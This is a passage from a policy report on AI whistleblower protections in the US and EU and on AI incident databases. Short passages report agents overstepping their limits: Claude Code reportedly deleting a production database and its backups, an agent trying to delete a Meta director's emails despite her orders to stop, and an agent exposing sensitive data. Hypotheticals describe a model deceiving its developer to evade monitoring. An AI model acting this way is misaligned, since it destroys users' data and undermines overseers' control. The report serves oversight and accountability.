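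Finally, the amendments would protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. This amendment is the most likely to worry developers, because an employee who wrongly decided that the official channels had failed could permanently expose a company secret.

### Whether existing law is enough

The best argument against a new law is that California already protects most of the people who would use it. They are protected when they report fraud, breaches of SB 53 or any other illegal conduct, and the courts may protect some warnings about lawful dangers. Bullock's criticism of the Great American AI Act also applies to the part of S. 1792 that covers federal violations. The stronger reasons for S. 1792 are that it protects reports of lawful dangers, covers contractors and applies in other states. The Institute for Law and AI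 adds that a clear and well-publicised statute could encourage even protected employees to report, since many will not know what section 1102.5 covers.

Developers might also fear that the general phrase "substantial and specific danger" would invite weak complaints. Bullock and Arnold expect the bill not to cover highly speculative fears about future harm. That limit would reassure companies, but it could also exclude some of the warnings that AI safety researchers consider most important, such as evidence that a model might behave dangerously once it becomes more capable.

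By mid-2025, Bullock and Arnold had seen no substantial industry opposition to the bill. They suggest one reason may be that companies can comply at low cost, simply by not punishing people who make lawful reports. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* advises employers to update their whistleblower policies whether or not the bill passes.

S. 1792 may not stay unopposed. Industry groups including the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed SB 53, although that bill contained much more than whistleblower rules (Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). Adding fines based on revenue and protection for public disclosure would give companies more reason to resist S. 1792. The sponsors may have to choose between a narrow bill that could pass and a wider one that would protect more of the people who see safety failures.

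## Whistleblower rules written for AI in US states and the European Union

California, Illinois and the European Union (EU) have whistleblower rules that specifically cover AI developers, but Congress has not passed a whistleblower law for AI. California's rules came first, as part of SB 53, and Illinois copied most of them.

### Which developers SB 53 covers

SB 53's ban on retaliation binds every "frontier developer", but only a "large frontier developer" must publish a safety framework and run an anonymous reporting channel, according to the statute as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later work on the model such as fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous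 calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue.

Outsiders can't easily tell which companies these are, because developers often don't disclose how much computing they used. As of 26 January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. Three days later, *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), METR's guide for AI companies' staff, also named Google and Anthropic among the developers governed by Californian and European rules. Employees of a company near the threshold may have to find out how much computing it used before they know their rights.

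The threshold may also become outdated, because more efficient training could let a company build a dangerous model with fewer operations. Only California's general whistleblower law would then protect its staff. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions, and must consider whether outsiders can verify that the law applies to a company.

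### What employees can report

The strongest protection goes to a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harmful theft of a model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves), loss of control that kills or injures someone, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer.

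Covered employees can report a breach of SB 53's transparency rules. They can also report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. They don't have to be right, but they need reasonable cause to believe that their information shows the breach or danger.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's activities will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also do one of these things:

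- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form, and from lawful activities of the federal government. A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion.

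This definition leaves out some serious dangers. If a person directs a model to carry out a cyberattack, the attack does not fit the second category, however much damage it does. The Institute for Law & AI also points out that a model could threaten hundreds of lives through separate failures at different times without risking more than 50 in any single incident. New York's general whistleblower law, by contrast, can cover a danger to one person.

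The threshold depends on the size of a possible disaster, so people can report a risk before anyone dies. A 1% chance of an incident that would kill 10,000 people could qualify. But the statute sets no minimum probability, and an engineer with an alarming test result may have little idea whether the model would injure 20 people or 2,000. The Institute expects this uncertainty to discourage reports.

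### Where a report can go

A covered employee can make either kind of report to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem. The law does not define "federal authority," and the Institute warns that the term may not include members of Congress. The law does not protect disclosures to journalists.

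Cal OES, the state office that receives developers' incident reports, is not on this list. An employee can still report a breach of SB 53 to Cal OES, because California's general law protects reports of illegal conduct to any government agency. But a covered employee who wants to report a danger that breaks no law has to go to the Attorney General or a federal body instead.

California's Attorney General runs a telephone hotline for whistleblowers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes an existing law that requires the office to keep a caller's identity confidential during its initial review, though the Institute criticises the state's outside channels for not requiring confidentiality. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests. From January 2027, the Attorney General must send the legislature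 and governor an anonymised annual summary of these reports.

The Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a dangerous release is legal, and the Institute has found no federal authority with established responsibility for such risks. An employee who reports such a release could therefore be protected from retaliation, but the office receiving the report might have no power to act.

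A large developer must give covered employees an internal way to report anonymously. It must update anyone who files a report every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in the report. This lets the board learn about problems that managers might prefer not to disclose.

The channel has weaknesses. SB 53 requires only a "reasonable" process, so a company might put its own lawyers in charge. It also doesn't forbid the company from trying to identify the reporter, which would be easier if only a small safety team could use the channel. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but needs the stricter "reasonable cause" for protection against retaliation. Someone with an honest but poorly supported suspicion could therefore use the channel properly,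 lose their anonymity, and have no claim under SB 53 if the company fired them.

### One suppressed result, three people

Suppose a large developer finds that its new model can give a novice expert-level help with a biological weapon. SB 53 requires the company to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results when it releases the model, but executives leave this result out. A security engineer who guards the model's weights, a contractor who helped run the test and a product manager preparing the launch have all seen the result. Each tells the Attorney General, and the company dismisses all three.

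**The security engineer** is probably a covered employee because the engineer's job is to prevent theft of model weights, which SB 53's whistleblower section counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death, injury or loss of property. The engineer can rely on both the missing result and the danger itself. But a court could limit the definition of a covered employee to staff who work directly on catastrophic risks.

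The product manager is probably not a covered employee under SB 53, unless the job includes deciding whether the model is safe to release. California's general whistleblower law still protects the manager, because leaving out the result appears to break SB 53. SB 53 expressly preserves that protection for employees who are not covered. But the manager is not guaranteed access to the anonymous channel.

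**The contractor** knows the most about the test but probably has no protection under either law, because both protect employees. A contractor who works full time for the developer could argue in court that they are really an employee, though few people would want to risk their income on winning. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) notes that California defines "employee" broadly and sometimes holds two companies jointly responsible as employers.

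Suppose the company publishes the result and follows its safety framework, but the framework lets it release the model with weak safeguards. The company may have broken no law, so the product manager loses protection. Only the engineer can still report safely, provided the release poses a specific and substantial danger.

The missing result could also have a lawful explanation. SB 53 lets developers redact information to protect public safety, which would likely cover details about biological weapons. The developer must normally describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. An employee who finds a result missing from the published summary should look for a redaction notice before concluding that someone hid it.

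### Proof and remedies

The burden of proof works as it would under S. 1792, the federal bill. Once a covered employee shows that the report probably contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway.

A court can also issue an order before the case ends. The employee must show reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the rules, and the judge must consider whether refusing the order would frighten other covered employees. The order stays in force during an appeal. For an engineer whose visa or unvested shares depend on the job, a quick order could be more useful than a payment years later.

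Lawyers disagree about how much money an employee could win under SB 53. The statute mentions legal fees, and Greenberg Traurig thinks employees can claim damages for any harm they suffer. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the remedies ambiguous and criticises the law for providing neither compensatory nor punitive damages. SB 53 doesn't exclude remedies under other laws, so a court may well allow damages. But the uncertainty will make cases slower and more expensive.

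The state's own penalty for retaliation is small. The Labor Commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000, at most 0.002% of a large frontier developer's revenue, while a false statement about its safety framework can cost the company up to $1 million.

SB 53 also forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports. If an agreement like OpenAI's old exit terms prevented a safety researcher from going to the Attorney General, that part of it would probably be unlawful. SB 53 would not stop a company from asking the researcher to agree not to criticise it in public, and the statute doesn't mention former employees.

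### The late amendments

Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and employees in any role. Between 2 and 5 September 2025, days before the final votes, amendments limited the new rights to covered employees. According to the committee's analysis, the changes left outside testers and auditors without protection. Other amendments cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped independent audits.

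*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), a San Francisco Public Press investigation, reports criticism from groups that had supported an early draft of the law. The Signals Network, which helps technology whistleblowers, called the narrower definition "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy complained that an employee could not predict whether the damage would be great enough to qualify.

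Under SB 53, covered employees can report a danger before anyone gets hurt, and any employee can report a breach of the act. Winshell is therefore wrong to report that employees have almost no protection until harm has occurred. Most types of critical safety incident require actual harm, but that definition only helps determine which employees are covered. Rosenberg's complaint is stronger, although the employee needs reasonable cause rather than proof.

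State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Winshell he believed the law protected reports made both before and after harm occurred. He said it was a bold step to protect reports of practices that might be legal. This protection was new for AI in California, but federal law already gave similar protection to aviation, car and railway workers, and health workers in the state also had it. Wiener said he could not recall the details of the late changes, and his office would not say who had asked for them.

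Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, gave a fuller defence. He said AI companies had worried about trade secrets and bad publicity, and that protecting too many people would let more of them use the law unfairly. The sponsors wanted to balance those concerns against public safety.

That argument is a better reason to limit who can receive a report than to exclude contractors. The law already does not protect reports to the press. A contractor who takes a suppressed result to the Attorney General exposes no more of the company's secrets than an employee who does the same. Covering contractors would probably have produced more weak complaints, but officials could have rejected those without leaving every contractor unprotected.

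The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations thought even the narrowed bill went too far. They told legislators that existing law was clear because it protected reports of illegal acts, whereas researchers often disagree about what is dangerous. They also wrote that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects reports of dangers to public health, but that law is about fraud against shareholders. Their stronger argument is that people will interpret "specific and substantial danger" differently until courts rule on its meaning.

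### New York

New York's law on advanced AI, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have protected employees and contractors who reported dangers. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version dropped those protections.

Whistleblowers in New York may still be better off than those in California, because New York's general whistleblower law covers dangers as well as illegal conduct and fills most of the gap. Bloomberg Law's *New York Expands Whistleblower Law to Shield Contractors* (2021) reports that the amendment extending the law to contractors and former employees also forbids employers to threaten to contact immigration authorities. The law could protect all three people in the example if they worked in New York, although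 they would usually have to try to tell the company first.

In September 2026, New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, publicly asked AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices. Anyone with inside knowledge can report anonymously through her office's online portal. Her alert did not identify a company or an investigation, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), a report by the local news site FingerLakes1.com. James can enforce the RAISE Act and a state data security law, and can act against fraud, hacking and privacy violations, including some breaches of federal law.

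Employees won't send reports to an office they have never heard of, however well the law protects them, and James's appeal addresses that problem. She also has to be able to assess the reports she receives. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that she announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November. If the unit hires people who understand model testing, engineers would have a good reason to bring it technical complaints. But James asked for reports of unsafe practices as well as illegal ones, and her powers mainly concern the illegal ones.

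Large developers must also register with the state by 1 January 2027, which should help outsiders find out which companies the RAISE Act covers.

### Illinois

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act uses California's definition of a covered employee and its thresholds for catastrophic risk. It adds the state's emergency management agency, which handles incidents, to the list of bodies to which employees can report dangers.

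Illinois and California's SB 53 both require an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois channel as an improvement on California's rules. Illinois does go further in checking developers by requiring an annual audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028.

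The Illinois whistleblower section is weaker in other ways. It does not shift the burden of proof to the company or provide for legal fees, and the Act does not let individuals sue. A security engineer would also find it slightly harder to qualify as a covered employee, because Illinois counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured.

Employees in Illinois can use the state's general Whistleblower Act instead. It already covered substantial and specific dangers, and the new law adds protection for any employee who discloses a breach of the AI law in good faith. Unlike the Whistleblower Act's main clauses on illegal conduct and danger, the new clause doesn't list who may receive a disclosure. An employee could argue that it protects even a disclosure to a journalist, but no court has considered this and relying on it would be risky.

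The Act also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts covered employees' reports from freedom of information requests, but it cites section 30, which has nothing to do with whistleblowers, instead of section 20. A court would probably correct the error, but legislators could remove the doubt before employees start filing reports.

More states may follow the same model. American Legal Blogger compares the Illinois reporting rules with those in a recent Connecticut law on AI.

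### The European route

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. From August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act. The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models normally apply to companies that trained a model with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and made it available in the EU.

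The Directive protects many more people than SB 53 does. It covers contractors, former employees, job applicants, shareholders, board members and people who work for suppliers, as long as they learned of the breach through work and had reasonable grounds to believe it was true. It also protects colleagues and relatives who could suffer retaliation. The Institute for Law & AI considers the lack of protection for relatives a serious gap in California, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

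Employees can report inside the company or go straight to the authorities. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days, and give feedback within three months after that. National authorities normally have the same deadlines, but can take six months to give feedback in justified cases. If the authorities don't take appropriate action in time, the person who reported to them can go public and remain protected. No US state's AI law gives a similar right when officials fail to act.

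A developer could release the model, and perhaps its successor, during the three months an employee may wait for an answer. The Directive allows immediate public disclosure of an imminent danger, but the employee risks a court later deciding that the danger was not imminent.

People can use an online whistleblower tool to send reports about the largest models to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises those models. The Directive protects people who report to EU bodies as it does those who report to national authorities. But its reply deadlines apply to companies and national authorities, so the AI Office may not have to answer within three months.

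The protection also varies between countries, because each one writes the Directive into its own law. Governments can choose whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports, and they set their own penalties for retaliation. Two employees of the same developer, one in Paris and one in Berlin, could therefore make the same report and have different rights. In March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice fined Germany and four other countries for failing to implement the Directive on time.

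Like California's general law, the Directive covers reports of breaches, although it includes suspected and likely ones. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Companies that sign it promise not to retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks, including weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They also promise to tell workers about their whistleblower policy every year. Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories; Meta declined to sign. The Commission can take the promise into account when it supervises a company, but an employee may not be able to sue the company for breaking it.

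Changes to the AI Act could affect which reports the Directive protects, because it covers reports of breaches and a company can't breach a rule that does not yet apply to it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would postpone many of the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The proposal did not postpone Article 87 or the duties on developers of general-purpose models, so the delays would matter most to people who work on high-risk systems and much less to staff testing the largest models.

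### How the regimes compare

The New York column describes the state's general law, since the RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-specific protection starts | January 2026 | None | January 2027 | August 2026 |
| Who can report a breach of the AI law | Any employee | Employees, former employees, individual contractors | Any employee | Almost anyone who learned of it through work |
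| Dangers that break no law | Catastrophic risks, covered employees only | Substantial and specific dangers | Catastrophic risks for covered employees; substantial and specific dangers under general law | Not under the Directive; Code signatories promise not to retaliate |
| Main outside recipients | Attorney General, federal authorities | Public bodies, including the Attorney General | Attorney General, emergency agency, federal authorities | National authorities, AI Office |
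| Anonymous internal channel | Large developers, for covered employees | Not required | Large developers, for covered employees | Depends on the country |
| Company's replies | Monthly updates | No deadline | Monthly updates | Acknowledgement in 7 days, feedback within 3 months |
| Can the employee sue? | Yes | Yes | Under the general law | Yes, under national law |

Whistleblowers' legal protection can depend more on where they work than on which company employs them. According to Kodama and Chen, the Directive's enforceable rights belong to employees whose contracts are governed by EU law, while SB 53 protects staff based in California. A researcher in San Francisco could send the AI Office evidence that a developer had misled it. But the AI Office is not one of SB 53's permitted recipients, and a court might not treat it as a government agency under California's general law, so the researcher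 might have to rely solely on the company's promise under the Code. Sending the same evidence to California's Attorney General would be safer if it also showed a breach of SB 53.

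## Public databases of AI incidents

Public databases collect AI incidents from across the industry, whereas a whistleblower usually knows about one company. The databases draw on news reports, court filings and posts by the people affected, so outsiders can search them without an insider's help. The AI Incident Database, which launched publicly in November 2020, relies on human editors. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger monitor that uses language models to sort the news.

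### How an event becomes an entry

Anyone can submit a source to the AI Incident Database by entering its link, title, author, dates and full text in a form. Editors then decide whether the source describes an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an event in which an AI system allegedly helped to cause harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. Editors record what the sources allege and do not rule on whether it is true.

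Incident 1558 is a typical case. On 9 April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency bankruptcy motion that contained legal errors generated by AI. Editors ask five questions about an event like this:

1. Is there a specific event? The firm filed the motion on a known date.
2. Is there an identifiable AI system? Editors need evidence that AI played a part, but not the name of the model.
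3. Did the AI help to cause the harm? Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it.
4. Was there harm, or credible near harm? If the lawyers had caught the errors in a private draft, the event would normally not count. Errors in a filed motion burden the court and the other parties.
5. Is the evidence good enough? One source can be sufficient if it supports the essential facts.

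If a submission meets the criteria, editors give the incident a number, a cautious title and a description of about 500 characters. They record who built the system, who used it and whom it harmed, and pair specific names with general categories, such as "law firms" for Sullivan & Cromwell, so that readers can find similar cases. They classify a danger that has not yet led to a specific event as an "issue" instead. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes how a backlog of such submissions had built up in the review queue.

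In the AI Incident Database, a later article, apology or court sanction becomes another report on the same incident. The database's *Enterprise AI systems* page lists 34 reports for the incident about Amazon's experimental hiring tool, which allegedly showed gender bias. The number of reports therefore measures press interest rather than harm. Reports on the same incident can also differ. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that punctured a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse. One headline reported that 54 workers were treated, and another reported that 24 were sent to hospital.

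A "variant" is a separate event involving the same system, similar causes and similar harm. If the tool behind the Sullivan & Cromwell errors put invented cases into another firm's filing, the second filing could be a variant. But editors can rarely label an event a variant when nobody has named the tool, so the database may fail to show that one product repeatedly produces the same error.

Editors match new reports to old incidents by hand. Russo and colleagues used 3,805 reports on 815 incidents to test software that ranks existing incidents by how similar in meaning they are to a new report. Comparing full descriptions as well as titles improved its ranking scores by 15 to 25 percentage points. Such software could shorten the search, but an editor would still have to judge whether the new report describes an existing incident or just a similar one.

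Researchers also classify the incidents using formal schemes. One scheme covers what the system was for, how it worked and why it failed. Another, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers the harm. Two people classify each incident independently under the CSET scheme, according to the database's page on it. Two schemes from MIT cover the type of risk, whether a human or an AI caused it, whether they did so intentionally, and whether it happened before or after release. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) says that in practice no scheme covers the full database. However, Abraham and colleagues used a language model to apply the MIT schemes to all 1,200 incidents on record in October 2025.

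### What an outsider can test with an entry

The Sullivan & Cromwell motion is a court document, so anyone can look up the cases it cites. The database entry would be good evidence against a claim by the firm that its lawyers check everything AI writes. The entry is much less useful for checking an AI developer's claims, because its title doesn't name an AI product, and Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to guess the developer from a law firm's clients or a product's popularity.

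Other entries do name the product. Incident 1572 is about false legal quotations that Westlaw's CoCounsel reportedly generated in *United States v. Farris*. If the company claimed that CoCounsel never invents quotations, an outsider could check the quotations against the real judgments, and one confirmed invention would disprove this. The entry couldn't disprove a claim that the tool rarely invents quotations, because it doesn't show how often lawyers use it without trouble.

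Incident 1424 concerns Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which reportedly deleted the infrastructure, database and backup snapshots of a website called DataTalks.Club. One of its two sources, the AI Incident Database's *Report 7027* (2026), is a first-hand blog post titled "How I Dropped Our Production Database". The blogger takes the blame in that title, but the incident's title attributes the deletion to the agent, and both could be partly responsible. If Anthropic claimed that Claude Code always asks before it deletes anything important, an outsider testing the claim would need to know the version, the permissions the user had granted, the commands the agent ran and whether the user approved them. The user may have kept most of this information, in which case the outsider would not have to rely on Anthropic for it.

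### Automatic monitoring

The OECD's monitor uses language models, rather than an editor, to decide on each case. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor starts from a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which plausibly could. The models also classify each article separately, and the event gets the most common label. For example, an event that looks like an incident is labelled a hazard if two of its three articles describe only a hazard. Another model writes the title, summary and other details.

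This is fast, but the OECD does not verify the articles. It also adds new articles to an event for only four days, and later ones are likely to appear as separate events. A court ruling a year later that AI was not to blame might never appear in the original entry.

In November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* included the case of a man who used ChatGPT to forge documents for a fake £154 million takeover bid. It listed as hazards Microsoft's lobbying over Chinese data centre parts and a forecast that AI could eliminate 800,000 German jobs over 15 years. The monitor's model classified Qantas's plan to cut 850 jobs as an incident on the grounds that the harm had already happened, although the cuts were still to come. Anyone using the OECD's totals as evidence about AI safety would first have to remove many entries like these.

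The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository accepts submissions from the public and includes events that could have caused harm. Its definition, quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, covers only events that become public, so it excludes anything a developer keeps secret. The MIT Risk Repository's AI Incident Tracker reclassifies entries from the AI Incident Database by type of risk and severity, and refers readers to that database for the sources, so finding an event in both is not independent confirmation.

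### Size and growth

The AI Incident Database publishes regular roundups of its new entries. It added 101 incident numbers from August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025, *AI Incident Roundup*) and 108 in the next three months. Judging by the numbering, it added another 109 from February to April 2026. It added 148 from May to July (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*), and the numbers have since reached at least 1783.

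The OECD's monitor held about 17,991 incidents and hazards when its newest entry was from 29 September 2026, and about 18,935 when its newest was from 10 November. It grew by roughly 22 entries a day, adding about as many in a week as the AI Incident Database did from May to July. The difference in growth is weak evidence of how much harm AI causes, since the OECD also counts hazards and does not require a human to approve each entry.

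The AI Incident Database's growth depends partly on what its editors choose to research. At least 15 of the 148 new incidents concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election there and searched back through the local press. Other small countries probably have similar incidents that no editor has looked for, so the count is not good evidence of a sudden crisis in Kosovo.

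### What the databases miss

The largest gap for anyone checking a developer's claims is events that happen inside companies. Atherton and McGregor normally exclude errors confined to testing and security demonstrations that have no victim. They count near harm only when something outside the system prevented the damage. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually doesn't. These rules are sensible for a record of harm, but if a model tried to evade monitoring during an internal test and the developer's safeguards stopped it, the event would probably not qualify even if the developer published it.

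The databases do include a few events that happened inside companies. In Incident 1471, an AI agent at Meta reportedly gave advice that exposed sensitive data to employees who weren't allowed to see it. Such events can become public only if the company discloses them or someone leaks them. An insider who tells a journalist can therefore create an incident record, though US whistleblower laws rarely protect people who go to the press.

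Near misses are also scarce in the databases. Incident 1542 is one example, in which an agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, despite her commands to stop. Many other people must have stopped an agent in time without reporting it. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries track near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

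Press coverage largely determines which harms outside companies enter the databases. Atherton and McGregor expect wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language news to be over-represented. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the OECD's data into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage while others fade or come and go. A theme can fade because the harm has become rarer or because the press no longer considers it newsworthy.

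The databases can influence the press in turn. Abraham and colleagues report that a blog post on the AI Incident Database's site described deepfake fraud as "a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale. An automated monitor could then treat the article as new evidence.

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton et al., 2024) describes unavoidable uncertainty about what caused an incident, how far the harm spread and how severe it was. News reports seldom include the logs or model versions that would establish the cause.

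### Borrowing from public health

Health agencies also have to act on late and incomplete reports, and during the COVID-19 pandemic they often classified the stage of an outbreak instead of trying to count every case. In April 2026 Abraham and colleagues applied this idea to AI incidents, defining six phases: no evidenced occurrence, rare occurrence, rapid expansion, endemic and unmitigated, endemic and mitigated, and rare and mitigated. "Endemic" means that a harm persists at a steady level. Each phase suggests a different response, such as early monitoring for a rare harm, or mandatory reporting and audits for one that is spreading.

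One method starts with incident counts from the AI Incident Database, corrects for late reports, divides by a measure of use and adjusts for media attention. It then uses statistical models to find points where the pattern changed. Self-driving cars served as the test case because California's compulsory collision reports show which incidents the press-based data should have included.

The press-based data matched California's collision data poorly. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match, and allowing for delays of up to six months raised it only to 0.20. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, against the 9.7% expected by chance. The pattern of collisions shifted at five points in California's data, and only two of these shifts appeared in the press-based data.

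The comparison was somewhat unfair to the database. California's reports include minor collisions that no newspaper would cover, while the database's figures included incidents in other states and Teslas under human supervision. But self-driving cars attract unusually heavy press coverage, so results for less visible systems could well be worse.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should assign the phases, using the statistics as one input. To show how, they read the incident reports themselves and picked out three turning points in California: Waymo's first incident in 2016, the expansion of its rival Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's exit in 2023. Two of these matched important shifts in the official data, which is encouraging, but they had already seen that data. A stronger test would be to give the press reports to several independent panels that had not seen the official data and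 check whether they agreed.

Their second case, deepfakes, has no official record to check against. After the adjustments, the 296 incidents showed a lasting rise from March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged. That date held up when the researchers varied the method's settings, but the label, which could matter most to a regulator deciding whether to act, depended on judgement. The six-phase rules classed deepfakes as endemic and mitigated, but the researchers changed this to unmitigated because nobody had shown that any measure reduced the underlying risk.

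### Rival definitions and incompatible reports

In July 2026, Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the definition, classification, monitoring, reporting and analysis of AI incidents, and listed unsolved problems in each area. The definitions conflict most over events that caused no harm, so correct counts of the same year's incidents can differ. Suppose a model in normal use deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, and the developer's safeguards stop it before it does any damage. This could be a critical safety incident under SB 53, but it would not be a serious incident under the EU AI Act, which generally requires actual harm. The OECD might list it as a hazard if a newspaper covered it, and the AI Incident Database would probably leave it out.

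Nobody has settled how to count repeated failures. If one faulty model gives dangerous advice through 50 companies' apps, that could be one incident or 50. Classification schemes also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues note that a scheme based on the AI techniques in use before transformers, the design behind current language models, would now put most incidents under "other". But updating the categories would make old and new figures harder to compare.

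The proposed forms for reporting incidents ask for different information:

| | European Commission | OECD | CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system | Database ID, serial or batch number, software version | How people were using it, its autonomy, other systems involved | Technical documents such as model cards |
| The cause | Open questions at first, root cause in the final report | Direct cause or contributing factor, with categories such as misuse and human error | Detailed categories from the start |
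| The harm | Mainly effects on users | Effects on many groups, including children and businesses | Also how often it happens and whether anyone can remedy it |

A researcher who combined these reports could probably say what kinds of harm had occurred, but might not be able to tell whether the same model had caused two of them. The forms are also vague on basic points. For example, the Commission asks for an incident's end date without specifying whether that means when the company fixed the system or when people stopped being harmed.

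Developers may not notice every incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Evidence of one failure can also be scattered among the developer, a cloud provider and the company whose app used the model. Sidhu and colleagues propose a common reporting template and monitoring guidelines, which would make records easier to compare. Companies would still need a reason to fill in the template, such as a legal duty.

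### Evidence that developers do not control

Supporters of press-based databases can reply that the alternatives rely on what a developer notices and chooses to share. A court, a journalist or a customer can get an event into a public database without the developer's consent. This advantage is greatest for products that millions of people use, because the victims are outside the company and can describe what happened.

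This advantage is much smaller for the claims that worry AI safety researchers most. Of the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026, Atherton puts 27 under scams, 25 under political influence, and only 11 under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. In many of the scams the AI tool worked as designed, so those cases provide little evidence of whether a developer tested its models properly. Developers also have indirect influence over what becomes public, because they hold the logs and can settle a lawsuit on confidential terms before much evidence comes out.

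Outsiders could still use a public database to check a developer's own list of incidents. If the database contains 20 confirmed incidents involving a developer's models and the developer's list includes only 12 of them, the list omits 40% of the incidents outsiders already know about. It probably omits a larger share of the incidents they don't know about, because a developer is most likely to notice incidents that newspapers report and takes the greatest risk by omitting them.

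## Confidential incident sharing and near-miss reports

Public databases miss most incidents that stay inside a developer, because no journalist or victim hears of them. A confidential system is meant to encourage reports of these incidents by hiding the sender's identity, limiting how anyone can use the report, or both. US aviation has run such a system since 1976, and AI developers have recently begun to share some safety information with each other in confidence.

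### Why companies keep incidents to themselves

A developer that writes down a failure creates evidence that a court may force it to hand over. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, write that people and companies in other fields commonly give legal uncertainty and fear of liability as top reasons for not reporting incidents. In one survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law kept opponents in a lawsuit from obtaining the reports. Some firms respond to the same fear by keeping fewer records, which leaves less to investigate.

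Companies also fear embarrassment, and a detailed report could reveal trade secrets to rivals or unfixed flaws to attackers. Prompts that got past one model's safeguards might also work on other companies' models.

Confidentiality spares a company embarrassment and keeps the details of an incident from rivals and attackers, as long as the recipient keeps the secret. It gives little protection against lawsuits unless a statute also prevents the reports from being used in court. Immunity is a separate promise that an authority will not punish people for what they report. If immunity is too broad, a company could escape punishment for its worst conduct by reporting it first.

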